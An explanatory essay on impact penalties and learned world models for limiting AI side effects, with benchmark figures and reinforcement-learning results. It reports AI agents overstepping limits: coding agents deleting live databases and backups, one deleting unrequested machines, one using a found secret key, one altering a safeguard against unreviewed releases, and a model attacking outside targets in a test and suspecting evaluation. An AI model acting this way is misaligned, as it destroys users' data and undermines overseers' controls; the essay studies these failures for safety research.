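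Language models can also forecast the results of actions, which an impact penalty requires. ToolEmu, one of the systems that *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reviews, uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools, so that researchers can see risky actions without real consequences. OpenAI uses a similar simulator to predict how a new model will behave. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, a second language model compared simulated coding sessions with real ones and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

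This is good evidence that language models can predict what an agent will see next. But a deletion command may return the same confirmation whether the deleted disk held test files or a company's only copy of its customer records. A model can predict that confirmation exactly without representing what was lost.

A model trained on general text will still miss two kinds of fact. It cannot learn about a harmful link from text until somebody has discovered the link and written about it, and people took about a decade to connect the cattle drug with the vulture deaths. Facts about one place, such as which of a company's databases uses which disk, may never appear in training text. An agent has to look them up, and it will do so only if it expects them to matter.

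### How often language-model agents cause side effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether agents make changes that the user did not authorise. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and a program checks the agent's changes against it. In one task, a user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent must not send new invitations to outside partners. In another, the agent should reply to a customer's email but not comment on the internal ticket linked to it.

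Eleven models each attempted every task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, so a test that measured only task success would have missed these changes. The rate varied from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models completed most tasks.

Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice had sent two with the same subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On the other tasks, they made unauthorised changes 8.4% of the time.

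Agents did worse on connected records in the benchmark mainly because they chose one of several candidates without asking, not because their changes spread along the connections. The rate was 22.1% when the target belonged to a series or thread and 21.0% when related records were spread across several tools, compared with 9.4% for isolated records. The difference disappears when the ambiguous tasks are excluded. The rates calculated from the paper's figures are then about 9% for series and threads, 7% for records spread across tools and 9% for isolated ones.

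Agents with a clear target handled connected records about as well as isolated ones, which is somewhat encouraging for the view that learned models will close the gap. But the test was easy in one important respect, because each model received the entire contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system along with the request. It could therefore see the relevant connections, which is rarely true in the systems that agents work on. The benchmark also counts any unauthorised change, even a harmless one, and the models it tests are no longer the most capable.

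Developers' own tests show rapid improvement. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows the rates of unintended outcomes OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns show the rates when the models were also given a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

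| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a related computer-use benchmark, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers, reports 89% fewer unintended outcomes than with GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

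Caution explains at least some of this improvement, though better predictions may also explain part of it. The approval policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without teaching it anything about the workplace, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be careful with consequential actions. An earlier result also suggests that caution helps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company's coding models had been more likely to destroy data when they found user edits made during the task. In training, OpenAI therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. According to a copy of the results published by the vendor OwnYourAI, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 to 0.76 over four earlier models, then to 0.88 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

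A more capable model is not always safer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that seriously unwanted actions were more common with this model than with the weaker GPT-5.5, and suspected that this was partly because the new model was more persistent. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated versions of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, it received 34 flags for such actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the improvement was just as large when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs.

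In several of the remaining cases, the agent had a good model of the system and of what it was doing. One agent needed to investigate duplicate notifications, so it found a service's secret key and used it to read messages. Another changed a safeguard that blocked it from releasing unreviewed code.

### Live data that coding agents destroyed

Other cases do look like failures of prediction. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April.

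The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, asked the agent why it had deleted the storage volume. According to a copy of Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, a copy of the system kept for testing, and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup the company could recover at first was three months old.

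An explanation that a language model writes after the event is weak evidence of what led to its action, but this one fits the command. Abdelwahab published the command on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and does not indicate what the volume holds or which systems depend on it.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletion commands sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands.

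This is the fourth way of losing a harm described earlier, in which the model represents a feature but not the action's effect on it. A coding agent can represent a company's live database, but if Crane's account is right, this one predicted that the database would be intact whether or not it deleted the volume. An impact penalty computed from those predictions would have been zero for the loss of the database, even with a high $\lambda$.

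Developers reported similar accidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that July. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes the case of Bruno Lemos, whose live database lost the contents of its tables. A screenshot of the model's output included the statement that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Such tests can safely empty and refill a test database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said that the model finished its task, then began an unrequested clean-up and passed a wrong file path to a second agent, which started deleting Kudish's personal files. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

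In a related case that OpenAI documented from inside the company, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that somebody's unsaved work might have been lost.

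### Knowledge a model can state and knowledge it acts on

Any of these agents would very probably have answered correctly if asked whether a test system and a live one can share storage. That knowledge made no difference because it did not affect what the agent expected its command to do. An impact penalty has the same limitation, since a fact can change the penalty only by changing the forecast of what happens if the agent acts or the forecast of what happens if it does nothing.

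Suppose an agent can fix a fault by deleting a test volume, for a task reward of 1. It could first check whether the live database uses the same volume, which takes time and lowers the reward to 0.99. If the volume is shared, the agent can use another fix that has the same reward. The only auxiliary goal is a working live database, which scores 1 if the agent does nothing.

If the agent's forecast includes a 10% chance that the volume is shared, deleting it at once lowers the expected score for the auxiliary goal to 0.9. The penalty is 0.1, for a total of $1 - 0.1\lambda$. Checking first has no penalty and earns 0.99, so the agent checks whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.1. If the forecast leaves out the possibility of sharing, deleting at once earns 1 with no penalty, and the agent never checks, even if the same model would give a 10% chance of sharing when asked directly.

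The two kinds of knowledge can diverge because a language model answers a question and chooses its next command in different contexts, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Because their method works from the agent's choices, it may miss things the agent has learned but fails to act on. They note that probing, which looks for information in a network's internal activity, might find such knowledge.

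A designer could try to bring more of this knowledge into the forecasts by having the language model predict, before each risky action, what would change if the agent went ahead and what would change if it did nothing. A program would then compute the penalty from these predictions. This would probably have helped at PocketOS, where asking what else used the volume might have been enough to prompt a check. It seems the most promising way for an impact penalty to use the broad knowledge of language models.

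The result would depend on the questions. A specific question about groundwater brings groundwater into the forecast, but somebody has to think of asking it. An open question avoids that problem but leaves the model to select the effects, and it is likely to select the ones that people often write about in similar situations. The answer could easily omit a small effect on many strangers downstream, even though the model could describe that effect in detail if asked about it.

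Labels on tools have a similar weakness. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software, lets a provider mark a tool as destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* points out that the standard treats these marks only as hints. They give the agent a relevant fact at the right moment, but they do not identify whose data it is about to destroy. The agent still has to find that out, and the paper's experiments suggest that this habit is hard to teach. None of the trained small agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when new tasks left this unclear.

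Better forecasts would not be enough unless the agent also gave weight to the harm they predict, which an impact penalty could help with. In tests described in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a sample of runs likely to lead to such attacks, the model always considered in its reasoning what was within the scope of the exercise, and often went outside it anyway. It also often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have changed its behavior. But if an agent does foresee damage to outsiders and goes ahead, a penalty computed from its forecasts can count that damage.

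## What training keeps in a model and what it discards

A learned model can represent features that matter to other people but not to the agent's task only if training preserves them. Whether it does depends on the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Most world models learn to reconstruct the agent's observations, to predict reward or value, or to predict their own compressed description of the next observation.

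Suppose a delivery robot has to collect a parcel. Its camera shows the parcel, the pavement and a distant bystander. The direct route along the pavement will force the bystander into the road, but a slightly longer route through a car park would avoid this. The robot's reward depends only on how soon it collects the parcel. An impact penalty can favour the longer route only if the robot's model represents where the bystander ends up.

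### Reconstructing what the camera shows

A reconstructing model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original, summed over all pixels.

Suppose the robot's image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The parcel covers 900 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5, so leaving it out adds $900 \times 0.5^2 = 225$ to the error. The paving covers 6,000 pixels, but its texture differs from flat grey by only 0.05, so leaving out the texture adds $6{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 15$. The bystander covers 10 pixels and differs by 0.5, so leaving them out adds 2.5. A model with little capacity therefore reduces its error six times as much by learning the texture of the paving as by learning that the bystander is there.

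Researchers noticed this effect in Dreamer, an agent that plans with a reconstructing model. *Dreaming* (2020) calls it object vanishing, because small or thin objects were often missing from the reconstructed images or out of position. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) reported that DreamerV3, a later version, sometimes missed things it needed for its task when the scene contained visual distractions.

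Simpler scenes give better results. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examines two models that predict images from the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes trained on the models' internal states recovered the state of the game nearly as well as more flexible probes, and interventions on the internal states confirmed that the models used this information.

Reconstruction helps an impact penalty because it rewards a model for representing a bystander whether or not the task involves them. Many engineers see this as a waste of capacity. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) splits the state into a part that affects the task and a part that does not, and removes the second part from the images the model must reconstruct. *TaskSense* (2026) filters out task-irrelevant visual information before the model encodes the image. A distant bystander would count as irrelevant background.

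### Predicting reward or value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs for planning. Let $v$ be a function that gives each state a value. A model with rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $p$ updates this value under a policy $\pi$ as follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

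Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. The agent can then use the simpler one. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies several successful systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

Suppose the robot's environment has four states, defined by whether the parcel has been collected and whether the bystander is on the pavement or in the road. With two actions, the transition probabilities contain $4 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ free numbers. If every value function depends only on the parcel, the model has to predict only the chance that the robot collects it. Up to 16 of the 24 numbers can then take any value, including all those that describe what happens to the bystander. Grimm and colleagues prove that a function adds no constraint if it is a weighted sum of functions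 already in the set, so adding more value functions about the parcel does not reduce this freedom.

Bisimulation compares states instead of models. Two states are equivalent if the agent would receive indistinguishable sequences of rewards from them whatever it did. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the corresponding distance as

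$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big( (1-c)\,\big|r(s_1,a) - r(s_2,a)\big| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_2,a);\, d\big) \Big),$$

where $c$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $W_1$ measures how far apart the two sets of possible next states are, using $d$ itself. Take two states that differ only in whether the bystander is on the pavement or in the road. Every action earns the same reward in both, and the next states again differ only in the bystander. The distance is exactly 0.

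In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained encoders so that distances between latent states matched this measure. Value equivalence allows a model to merge the robot's two states, but this method pushes it to merge them. In a simulated motorway drive, their agent learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day, which is sensible for driving. However, the objective does not distinguish a cloud from a person who never affects the reward.

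A bystander who blocked the robot's path would delay the parcel, so the model would have to include them, but only their position as an obstacle. The reward would still be the same whether or not they stepped into the road to get out of the way.

High reward is also weak evidence that a model's forecasts are accurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared the latent states that models predicted with the ones they later inferred from real observations. In one task, an agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright. When TD-MPC2, an agent trained on reward and value, received the true positions and velocities, it earned 878 points and its 30-step forecasts scored 83.4% (100% is perfect). A version that received a single image plus the velocities earned 865 points, but its forecasts scored 5.0%. An impact penalty computed from the second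 version's forecasts would have been almost meaningless, even though that version performed the task well.

### Predicting a learned description

In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each observation into a latent state, and a predictor forecasts the next latent state rather than reconstructing an image. Because the encoder also produces the target of the forecast, it can make prediction easier by leaving out information. If it gave every image the same latent state, the forecast would always be right. Designers prevent this collapse with an extra loss term that makes the latent states vary, but the term does not specify which features they should vary with.

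*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that the latent state discards whatever the predictor cannot forecast. This is intentional, since it saves the model from learning every flicker of light. But people are also hard to forecast. If a bystander near the robot steps left or right at random, including their position in the latent state adds an error that no predictor can remove.

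Unpredictable features can survive if they help to predict others. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects a whole set of features at once. Write $Y_t(S)$ for the values of a set of features $S$ at time $t$. Among the sets that fit the latent state's capacity, training selects one that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

the information that the set's present values carry about its own next values.

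Suppose the robot's latent state has room for two yes-or-no features. The bystander moves left or right at random, and their dog follows one step later. The bystander's current position predicts the dog's next position, so this pair carries one bit of information about its own future. The parcel and a poster on a wall both stay where they are, so that pair carries two bits, and training keeps the parcel and the poster. Without other predictable details competing for the space, training might have kept the bystander because their position helps predict the dog's.

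Levy and colleagues confirmed both effects in small models trained on collages of photographs. A random signal, which worked like a traffic light, became easier to read from the latent state the more it helped to predict which photograph would change next. In another test, two pairs of photographs competed for space in the latent state. Making one pair more predictable pushed the other out, although the other pair had not changed. A designer therefore cannot tell from the bystander's properties alone whether a model will include the bystander.

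Features that change slowly have an advantage because their next value is nearly the same as the present one. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, trained several models on a version of Pong in which the agent controls both bats, then used probes to test for the ball, the bats and the score. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

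| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM, a standard JEPA | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| SMWM, which also learns to infer the agent's actions | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA, which also learns to predict visual changes | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The untrained network contained a fair amount of information about all three features, and training LeWM removed nearly all of it for the ball and the bats. The latent state had enough room to keep this information, because it had 192 dimensions and six numbers are enough to describe the game apart from its velocities. After a search for better settings, LeWM kept the information about the bats and most of the information about the ball, but in a golf game three of the four features remained almost unreadable even after the search.

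These models are also weak on speed. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) traces this to the prediction target, which in many of these models encodes a single image and so does not show how fast anything is moving. In the tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, which also covered other kinds of model, errors were mostly 0% to 7% in reading positions and 3% to 22% in reading velocities. The robot would need the bystander's speed to forecast whether they will meet.

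### Features that the agent changes but does not need

A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its task does not involve. Pendharkar (2026), *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tests this case, although the paper is mainly about features that an agent needs but cannot control. In the test, a small patch in the corner of an image is in one of two states, over a moving background that is easy to predict. Versions of the test differ in whether the agent's actions change the patch and whether the patch determines the reward. The table shows how often a probe read the patch correctly from the latent state, where guessing would give 50%.

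| What the model learns to do | Agent changes the patch, reward ignores it | Agent cannot change the patch, reward depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 100% | 100% |
| Predict the next latent state | 51% | 52% |
| The same, given the agent's action | 51% | 52% |
| Predict the next latent state and infer the agent's action | 67% | 52% |
| Predict the next latent state and the reward | 51% | 100% |

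Only the middle column matters for impact penalties. Training with reconstruction kept the side effect in the model, while adding reward labels to latent prediction did not help the model keep it. The 67% is an average of three runs, one of which reached 100% while the other two stayed near chance.

Levy and colleagues suggest that a JEPA that receives the agent's actions should favour the features those actions affect. That would help impact penalties, but they have not tested it with real actions, and the third row of the table is evidence against it. Pendharkar's images are tiny, though, and Pendharkar does not claim that large models fail in the same way. Reconstruction might also work less well for the robot's bystander, who covers a thousandth of the image, than for the patch, which covers a sixteenth.

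Training a model to infer the agent's action from two successive latent states encourages it to represent what the action changes directly, but the model can still omit indirect effects. In Pong, SMWM learned the bats almost perfectly this way but lost the ball, which the agent moves only by hitting it with a bat. Many side effects are indirect in the same way. The robot's model could learn to infer each turn of the wheels from the robot's own movement, without representing the person who has to step aside.

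### Accurate predictors with the wrong map

A language model is trained to predict the next word, so its objective, like image reconstruction, concerns the observation itself. Researchers have used such models to test whether accurate prediction requires a correct representation of what produces the observations.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a program can do well on the usual test, which checks whether its next move is legal, without representing the board. In a game where players drop discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

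They then trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from the shortest routes between the ends of real taxi rides, some from shortest routes under varying traffic, and some from random walks. Every kind of model gave a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the first kind were the shortest possible.

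Two further tests gave different results. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The second checks whether, when two routes lead to different situations, the model recognises the continuations that are possible in only one of them. A perfect score on either is 1.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Model parameters | Recognising the same situation | Recognising different situations |
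|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest under varying traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The gaps mattered when the models had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-path model's turns with the valid turn it had ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes were still valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time with half of its turns replaced, but the street map reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets. The language models of the time had similar gaps. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in a set but scored 0.21 on recognising when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans.

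In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what such models learn instead. They trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

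Their tests on the board game Othello most closely resemble the problem with impact penalties. They trained models on the moves of games and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Predicting the next move requires only knowing which moves are legal, so the models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike, a coarse-graining that no designer chose. An impact penalty that relied on such a representation would miss any change to the board that left the legal moves the same.

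### Planning models learned from data

In symbolic planning, a model describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false, and a planner searches for actions that make the goal true. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that learning such models from data could make side effects both more likely and easier to prevent.

When people write a model by hand, they usually develop the goal along with it. Someone describing the effects of a robot's movements may realise that the robot could hit a vase, and add keeping the vase intact to the goal. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may never have thought about the room in that detail. They may not know which facts the model contains, or may misunderstand them, for example by not knowing how small an object must be to count as small in the model. Learned models may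 also bring in untrained users, who expect a planner to apply common sense as a person would.

However, a general-purpose learned model may include facts that nobody thought to mention in the goal. In an earlier example from Klassen and colleagues, a truck drives to a factory and leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal concerns only the truck, but the model includes a fact for each patch of oil. A planner can therefore look for a plan that changes fewer facts or leaves the animals able to reach their own goals. In this case, the truck cleans up a few patches.

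The example shows what a rich model makes possible, but people wrote the oil into that model by hand, so it doesn't show that training will produce one. Klassen and colleagues recognise this and call for more effort to learn effects beyond those that matter to a particular objective. They warn that safety methods will otherwise be inadequate on learned representations. Filtering out task-irrelevant information works against this goal.

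### Which omissions shrink with scale

More capacity should help a reconstructing model. Once it has learned the parcel and the paving, the bystander is among the largest errors left, so representing the bystander is one of the main ways to reduce its remaining error. More data also helps if it covers new situations, and the Manhattan results suggest that coverage matters more than volume. The model trained under varying traffic had 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model and was trained on about ten times as many routes, but its map was hardly better. Training on random walks, which visit streets that an efficient driver would avoid, improved the map a lot. An agent that learns mainly from its own efficient behaviour will have similar gaps around places it never visits for its task.

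In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined why the planet model had failed. The model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. More data helped, but with diminishing returns, and giving each symbol a longer internal description hardly helped. Using continuous coordinates, adding noise during training and letting the model see only the most recent positions helped much more. With these changes, the model developed internal representations of Newton's forces, which shows that the omission could be corrected without making the model larger.

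Omissions that follow from the training objective are harder to fix. When Pendharkar increased the latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions, the accuracy of reading the unpredictable patch rose only from 51% to 56%. Under a bisimulation objective, the distance between the robot's two states is zero however much data or capacity the model has. A larger model may still represent the bystander by chance, but its training does not reinforce that representation.

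Changing what a model has to predict can quickly make it keep a feature. In Pendharkar's experiment, reward labels on 2% of the steps let a probe read the patch 77% of the time, and labels on 5% raised this to 100%. But the patch determined the reward, and a reward won't depend on the bystander unless a designer thinks of them. Grimm and colleagues prove that, as the sets of policies and value functions grow, the set of equivalent models shrinks until only the true one remains. In the robot's four-state world, one value function that depends on the bystander cuts the undetermined numbers from 16 to at most 8, and a second, independent one cuts them to none. Much as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest, training on many different tasks could have this effect without anyone listing the features, but only for features that matter to at least one task.

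MotionJEPA suits impact penalties better because it does not depend on anyone's goals. It learns to predict a description of the difference between successive images, so training favors representing whatever visibly changes. Karmann and colleagues found that it kept every feature in all three of their simulated games. The robot's model might keep the bystander for the same reason, if ten moving pixels are enough to register and the camera is still pointing at the bystander when they step into the road.

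## Whether a more detailed model gives a better penalty

If training keeps the bystander in the delivery robot's model and the river in the factory's, the penalty can count harm to them. But a model detailed enough to include them also includes many other things that change whenever the agent acts, and the penalty counts those changes too.

### When every action changes the weather

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they are as large as they can get. Suppose differences in the weather double every day. If opening a factory gate changes the air pressure nearby by a billionth of its usual range, the change spans the whole range after about 30 days, because $2^{30}$ is about a billion. From then on, the weather with the gate open differs from the weather with the gate shut as much as one year's weather differs from another's.

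Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment the usual baselines produce a large penalty for everything the agent does, so the agent does nothing. The designer can lower the penalty's weight $\lambda$ until the agent acts, but the penalty may then be too weak to prevent harm, because it does not distinguish harm from chaotic change.

This can happen to the factory agent even if its model includes water. The cheap process earns 1 and fouls the water, and the safe process earns 0.9 and keeps it clean. Let the penalty be the average change in 100 yes-or-no features. One is whether the water is clean, and the other 99 describe the weather two months later, such as whether it rains in a certain town on a certain day. Running either process disturbs the air, so each weather feature differs from the do-nothing forecast half the time. The expected penalty is $(1 + 49.5)/100 = 0.505$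 for the cheap process and 0.495 for the safe one.

The agent prefers the safe process to the cheap one only if $\lambda$ is above 10, but it stops working once $\lambda$ reaches about 1.98, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it choose the safe process. If water were the only feature, any $\lambda$ above 0.1 would make it choose the safe process.

Using the largest change instead of the average is worse, because at least one of the 99 weather features is almost certain to differ, which gives both processes a penalty of 1. Arbital describes this as a penalty that has maxed out. It adds the same amount to every action, so the agent chooses as if it had no penalty. The entry also warns that the penalty can seem to work during training, when the agent's model may connect its actions to only a few things. The penalty maxes out later, when the agent has learned how far its effects spread and may be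 too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

How serious the problem is depends on which actions set off the chaos. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If a penalty blocks only atypical actions, the agent can still do most tasks.

Designers can try coarser features, but Lindner and colleagues see two difficulties. The environment is still chaotic, and the effects can show up even in coarse features, as when a storm changes a region's average rainfall. An advanced AI may also change its own features to improve its forecasts, and its designers would then have no control over how fine those features are. Making the agent worse at prediction would reduce the incentive to do nothing, but the agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects.

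### Comparing probabilities instead of single forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein gave the best reply to this difficulty. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins. They argue that this should count as a low impact, because many small things could have tipped such a close election. The impact depends on whether the AI's action changed the probability of Alice's victory beforehand.

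Take a yes-or-no feature that has probability $p$ whether or not the agent acts. Two separate forecasts of it disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for an even chance. The difference between the two probabilities is $|p - p| = 0$. Applied to the factory, this gives:

| What the penalty compares | Cheap process | Safe process | $\lambda$ at which the agent chooses the safe process |
|---|---|---|---|
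| Water only | 1 | 0 | Above 0.1 |
| Water and weather, single forecasts | 0.505 | 0.495 | None |
| Water and weather, probabilities | 0.01 | 0 | Above 10 |

A penalty that compares probabilities also covers deliberate use of chaos. Arbital's entry raises the possibility that an agent whose every movement changes the weather might as well steer a hurricane at a target, since the air would have moved anyway. If the agent can steer the hurricane, the probability of one at the target rises from almost 0 to almost 1, which increases the penalty.

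Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021 but knew of no impact penalty that used it. Attainable utility preservation comes close, because a Q-value is an expected total reward, averaged over everything the agent cannot predict. Its baseline is a set of fixed values rather than a random state, as Naiff and Goel note. The SafeLife experiments give some support, since this penalty worked far better than a penalty on every changed cell when yellow cells appeared at random. The comparison is loose, though, because the yellow cells appeared whatever the agent did and the two penalties used different baselines.

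The reply depends on the agent's ignorance. With a perfect model, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the comparison would again be between two single forecasts. Weather forecasts are unlikely to come close to this soon, because if differences double daily, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. But an advanced AI might predict people's reactions well. Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of AI. If the AI can foresee such effects, any weight on the penalty may either stop it from acting or let it have a large impact.

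Arbital's entry raises a different objection to counting only foreseeable effects, which is whether an agent could then release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Whether the penalty would catch this depends on the model's features. In the earlier example, a chemical plant's by-product gave one in 10,000 of 500,000 people a serious illness. If the model has a separate feature for each person's health, each probability shifts by 0.0001, so the average and largest changes are also 0.0001. If it instead has one feature for the number of people who fall ill, that number rises by 50, so the less detailed model gives the larger penalty.

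### One large loss among thousands of small changes

Estimated probabilities are never exact, so some noise remains. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise shifts every one of them by 0.01. The average change is then 0.01. If the agent completely destroys one feature, such as a river, the average rises by only about 0.0001, a hundredth of what the noise contributes. The more features the model has, the less each loss adds.

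The largest change rises from 0.01 to 1 when the agent destroys the river, so a penalty based on it reflects the loss. But a harmless change can raise the penalty just as much. In Arbital's recurring example, an AI is asked to paint cars pink. Painting a car changes its colour completely, so the penalty reaches 1 as soon as the agent paints one, and it stays at 1 if the agent also fouls a river.

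Exempting the task and its consequences from the penalty does not solve this. Arbital's entry points out that people noticing their cars are pink is a consequence of the task, but if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, the paint's spread is too.

A measure between the average and the maximum does better with noise. If the penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared changes,

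$$d = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2},$$

the noise alone gives 1, the loss of one feature raises this to about 1.41, and the loss of a second raises it to about 1.73. Large changes stand out, and later ones still count. The formula can't tell a repainted car from a ruined river, however, because both shift one feature by 1.

Relative reachability avoids dilution in a different way. When the robot broke the vase, it could no longer reach two of four states, a deviation of 0.5. If the model gains ten more yes-or-no features that the agent can set as it likes, the robot loses access to 2,048 of 4,096 states, and the deviation is still 0.5. But a scratch that nobody can remove also makes half of all states unreachable. If an action makes ten trivial changes that the agent can't reverse, the deviation is $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 0.9990. If the same action also permanently destroys a river, the deviation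 rises only to about 0.9995. A finer model represents more of these trivial losses, so the deviation is close to its maximum for almost any action.

### Planetary orbits and human deaths

Whatever formula combines the changes, someone must still decide how much each one should count. Naiff and Goel retell an example from Armstrong in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the penalty measures the mass that the AI displaces, killing every human would add a trivial amount in comparison, because all people together weigh roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$ kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. An AI with this penalty might accept any number of deaths if they helped it restore the balance.

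Comparing probabilities doesn't help here, because the AI can estimate the change in the planets' orbits. Describing the world in terms of familiar large objects instead of atoms doesn't help either, since planets are as familiar as people. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact needs some account of what matters to humans.

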